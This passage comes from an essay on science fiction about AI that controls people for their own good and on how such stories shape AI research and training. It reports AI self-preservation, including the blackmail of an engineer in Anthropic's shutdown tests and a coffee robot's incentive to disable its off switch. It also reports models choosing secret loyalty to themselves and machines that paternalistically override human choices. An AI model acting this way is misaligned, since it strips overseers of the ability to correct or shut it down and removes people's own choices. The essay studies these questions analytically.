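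The best reply is to let people choose separately. Jasper could have stayed in the City and Clarke could have left, giving humanity two chances of surviving instead of one. This is impossible only if the rescuer insists on having everyone, as ALIE, the humanoids and the Superhappies all do.

If everyone has to share one outcome, the calculation needs a single *v*, even though people disagree about how much managed life is worth. Suppose 60 per cent of them value it at 0.3 and 40 per cent at 0.9, for an average of 0.54. If *p* is 0.5, the average favours accepting the rescue, although a majority would vote to refuse it. The calculation can't show whether the average or the majority should decide.

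A more basic complaint is that rights shouldn't be weighed against benefits. On this view, people have a right not to be controlled, and a machine can't justify violating it by the good that results. Nozick held that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of even a very good goal. But he left open whether they still hold when the alternative is what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction is a fair example of that. Rights also protect the people who want to be rescued. Clarke's right not to live in the City doesn't obviously entitle her to destroy it while others are living there.

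Nearly everyone who refuses a rescue in these stories has the same problem, because they decide for other people without asking them. Screen Rant's *The 100 Season 3 Finale Review* notes that the fate of the world rests on Clarke's shoulders. Caleb, Caroline and the Confessor each decide for billions of people.

In their defence, they rarely have time to hold a vote, and doing nothing would also decide everyone's fate. Someone in that position should at least try to choose what the others would choose, and tell them the truth afterwards. Clarke falls short on honesty in the fourth season, when she lets her people believe that their grounded spaceship can shelter all of them from the radiation, although it has room for only about a hundred.

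## What the stories did to AI research and public opinion

A researcher who names a story in print has clearly used it, but a resemblance between a story and later research is much weaker evidence of influence. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines conclude that they must protect themselves to go on serving humanity. AI researchers later said much the same about real machines, but anyone can see without reading the story that a machine can't do its job when it is switched off. Ideas have also passed from research to fiction, as when *The 100* borrowed Bostrom's term for the title of its third-season finale.

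### Brooms, genies and coffee

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and almost drowns because he can't stop it. Wiener expected such disasters "not merely in the world of fairy tales but in the real world". One of his examples was a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If those rules don't match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including the country's survival.

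The apprentice didn't tell the broom to stop when the tub was full, and he can't cancel his order. Either problem alone would do little harm, because a broom that stopped at a full tub wouldn't need to be controlled, and one he could call off would only leave a wet floor. Wiener combined the two problems in his warning that people who can't interfere with a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Sledge sealed the humanoids' brain against interference and gave it a purpose he came to regret.

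Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw". The writer Samuel Arbesman takes his point to be that it is hard to know in advance what you truly want. The story still appears in lectures on Wiener's paper. Rose-Hulman's university slides, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, include a question for students about which uses of AI the story fits.

Yudkowsky wrote his own wishing story, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), in which you own a device that can bring about any outcome you specify, and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You ask for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body clear. You wanted her out alive and unhurt, and would have added many other conditions if you had thought of them, but the device acted only on the distance.

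In a 2016 talk, he described Wiener's broom mathematically. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few buckets it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, but another bucket might raise that to 99.99 per cent, and flooding the workshop doesn't lower its score, so it keeps pouring. The humanoids take away Aurora's kitchen knives for the same reason.

Yudkowsky treats Asimov's laws in his work mainly as a mistake to correct. When the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute, the research group he had helped to found, used the publicity to argue on a website called *3 Laws Unsafe* that the Three Laws would not make a real AI safe.

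In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". He thought the real danger was a machine that becomes very good at achieving something other than what people want. Even a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch. He illustrated the danger with stories of a genie who grants three wishes, in which the third wish often has to undo the first two.

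Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. To see why the uncertainty helps, suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80 per cent chance of making people 10 points better off and a 20 per cent chance of making them 20 points worse off.

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

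Let a person who knows which it is decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will press it only when the action would be harmful. But if the robot thinks people judge no better than a coin toss, letting them decide is worth only half as much as acting at once, so it should act. That is roughly what the humanoids think of Underhill. Russell admits that people are irrational and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values. A machine has to allow for that, but if it does so too freely, it could dismiss Underhill's wish to drive his own car as a lapse.

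### Fictional evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing they mentioned was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that hardly anyone thinks the films are prophecies, but people still reason from them as if they were historical cases. In a 2011 summary on the forum LessWrong, the user MinibearRex described this as a problem of bad data, because writers invent and select events for the purposes of fiction, so those events don't represent the real world.

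A machine that protects people sensibly gives a writer little plot, so the number of disasters in science fiction is not evidence of how common they would be in reality. Writers also choose how their stories end. In *The 100*, humanity survives after Clarke pulls the lever, but the series had to continue into a fourth season. Her success is not evidence that people can manage without a machine's protection, because another writer could easily write a story in which they fail.

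Vivid detail makes matters worse. Suppose a story depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A film can't show a range of possible futures, so it shows one in full, and the audience leaves with a clear picture of something improbable.

A story can still show that a goal is incomplete. To refute the claim that a machine told to guard people from harm must leave them better off, Williamson needs only one consistent case in which the machine does as it was told and people are worse off. The number 2 likewise refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd, even though it is an unrepresentative prime. A lawyer checking a lease similarly imagines a dishonest tenant without predicting that one will move in.

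A fictional counterexample has to be consistent, and authors can cheat. Prime Intellect gives in to Caroline because of numbers that Williams made up. Even a sound counterexample shows only that a goal allows a terrible plan. It can't show how likely anyone is to build a machine with that goal, or whether the machine would choose that plan over other plans the goal allows.

Yudkowsky later faced his own objection. He had put an argument about AI into a fictional dialogue, and a reader accused him of generalising from fictional evidence because the story's events seemed to settle more than its arguments did.

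### What surveys found

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, published a survey of around 300 works of fiction and non-fiction from the English-speaking West. They sorted the hopes in these works into four kinds and paired each with the fear it turns into:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their humanity to get them.
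- They hope for a life free of work, and fear that nobody will need them.
- They hope machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that they will stop needing one another.
- They hope AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn on them.

Cave and Dihal thought that control decides whether people see the hope or the fear in each pair. The rescue stories fit the first three pairs well. Prime Intellect abolishes death, and Caroline no longer considers herself human. The humanoids abolish work, and Underhill sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do. Yudkowsky's failed utopia gives Stephen Grass a perfect companion and takes away his wife. In each case the fear comes true because the machine delivers what people hoped for. The fourth pair fits less well, because Colossus takes power while still pursuing the goal its builders gave it.

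Cave and Dihal worked with Kate Coughlan on a second study the same year, a nationally representative survey of 1,078 people in the UK. They described the four hopes and four fears and asked people how each made them feel. Only two of the eight, longer lives and easier lives, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes worried people more than they excited them. When asked what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. People also tended to feel they had no influence over how AI developed.

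The survey can't show that stories made people anxious, though the robots in those answers may well have come from films. A warehouse worker can fear for his job without having read Čapek, and people who already distrust machines may choose to watch films about bad ones. In a 2018 survey experiment that came closer to testing the effect of fiction, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among heavy viewers, opposition was stronger when the survey reminded them of popular culture first. That suggests films matter when people are reminded of them, but it doesn't show how films had changed anyone's views over the years. Neither survey tested the effect of stories in which a machine takes control for people's own good.

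### Scoring the machines' decisions

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried to measure how badly fictional machines behave and whether a real AI model would do better. They prompted a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to list science fiction and popular science works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each of the 824 works it listed, the model picked out the important moments, described the situation and what the machine did, and generated some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers, all drawn from the model's memory rather than from the works themselves.

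Three people checked only a small part of this, marking 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*, as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. They approved of 21.2 per cent of the decisions the fictional machines had made. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked whether each answer was desirable, agreed with the raters 79.4 per cent of the time. When the model instead checked answers against a written list of rules, the best lists raised agreement to 95.8 per cent. One of those lists was Asimov's Three Laws after Gemini had amended them once. The original laws produced 91 per cent agreement.

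The first two figures measure different things. A fictional machine is scored only on what it did, while the model is scored on whether it labels answers correctly, which includes labelling it undesirable to turn the planet into paperclips. Random guessing would score about 52 per cent. Dropping the answers that divided the raters also made the test easier, and the model's training data probably included writing about all six works. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that stories need to be exciting enough for people to pay for them.

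Working from memory, the model gave Skynet a protective goal that it doesn't have in *Terminator 2*. In the film, Skynet starts a nuclear war to save itself, but in the benchmark it prepares to launch because of "the imperative to preserve life on this planet." The raters and Gemini all preferred asking human experts or talking to humanity first. That is reassuring, but asking whether a robot should let Underhill drive would be much more informative, because nearly anyone would disapprove of a nuclear strike on major cities.

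A language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misunderstood instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent, utilitarian calculation (adding up harms and benefits) for 14.6 per cent, self-preservation for 5.1 per cent and lack of empathy for 0.5 per cent. If the tags are even roughly right, Hollywood's silly theory describes little of science fiction.

Sermanet and colleagues think their results count against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a model with broad knowledge seems to understand that people don't want to be made into paperclips. But their test measures whether a model can tell which answers people would approve of. In Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, the AI can also tell what people would approve of, but it still paralyses their faces.

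### Stories as training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes stories about AI. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the anthropologist Beth Singler looked for traces of these stories in two long conversations that Shanahan had in March 2024 with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. When asked in a whisper to write a story about its situation, the model wrote about "Charlie", an AI that longs to talk freely while an organisation watches it. Shanahan and Singler traced the imagery in the conversations to scripture, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities, and suggested thinking of the model as playing a character.

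Their sources are plausible, but the evidence is again based on resemblance. Anthropic hadn't published the training text, and they had no version of Claude trained without science fiction to compare.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made the comparison directly, on much smaller models. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile portrayals of characters such as HAL. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions, such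 as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The figures show how often the models chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

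Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones here, though timing mattered. When the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of training, the first figure rose to about 73 per cent. Some of the difference remained after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time.

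This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model answers such questions, but weaker evidence about fiction. The filter removed technical papers and news as well as novels, and the added documents included research papers and textbook chapters alongside science fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, using old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kindly AI, it worked much less well. They suggest that novels spend too many words on scenery and other characters, or that a small model can't generalize from a pleasant raft trip to a decision about its own shutdown.

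### Anthropic blames science fiction

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which AI models, playing an AI at a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it "most likely" got from science fiction. The paper supports this with the finding that a Claude model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

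The researchers then trained models on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have. In one experiment, these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The researchers value stories because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. In their other experiments, training a model on examples in which an AI resists temptation cut bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 per cent.

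Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported the explanation under a headline firmer than "most likely". In its own post on X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." That covers far more than novels, including forum arguments and AI safety researchers' warnings. Even if good stories reduce blackmail, bad stories may not have caused it, just as a headache that aspirin relieves wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. To find the cause, Anthropic would have to train a model without the suspect stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

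Anthropic also tries to influence how Claude sees itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Claude's intended values, and The Decoder reports that in it Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as neither a science fiction robot nor a digital human.

### Benevolent tyrants and villains

The blackmailing models didn't always sound evil. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues give as typical, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and decides to use what it knows about the engineer's affair. Asimov's Machines use the same argument to justify protecting themselves. After training on conversations about ethical dilemmas, the model wrote that having this goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it." Unlike Williamson's humanoids, it had stopped putting its goal above everything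 else.

It matters whether a model learns more from a villain like AM or from a machine like the humanoids, which is polite, tireless and sincerely trying to help. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) gives some reason to worry about what models learn from the humanoids. It describes an experiment in which existing models were trained further on thousands of short stories about human beings. In some of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. With only 100 such stories among 6,000, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

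In another test, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The trained assistant picked up the bee habit more often than the crow habit. It seems to copy the characters that most resemble it, and a chatbot resembles an obliging household robot far more than a computer that tortures its captives. If the pattern holds for stories about AI, the humanoids might be a more dangerous example than the torturing computer. This is still a guess, because the experiment used only human characters.

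None of these experiments separates benevolent tyrants from plain villains. Tice and colleagues' bad examples were AIs that deceived people, sought power or avoided shutdown, and their questions tested for the same behaviors. A model could pass nearly all of them and still say it should take away Underhill's car keys to protect him.

A proper test would train copies of one model on three sets of stories of equal length. In the first set, the machine would want power for itself. In the second, it would overrule people for their own good, doing as much harm as the machine in the first. In the third, it would warn people and then accept their refusal. Researchers would then need to ask each copy about paternalism. For example, they might describe a patient who understands the risks of an operation and refuses it, and ask whether to respect her decision, keep arguing, or book the operation without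 telling her.
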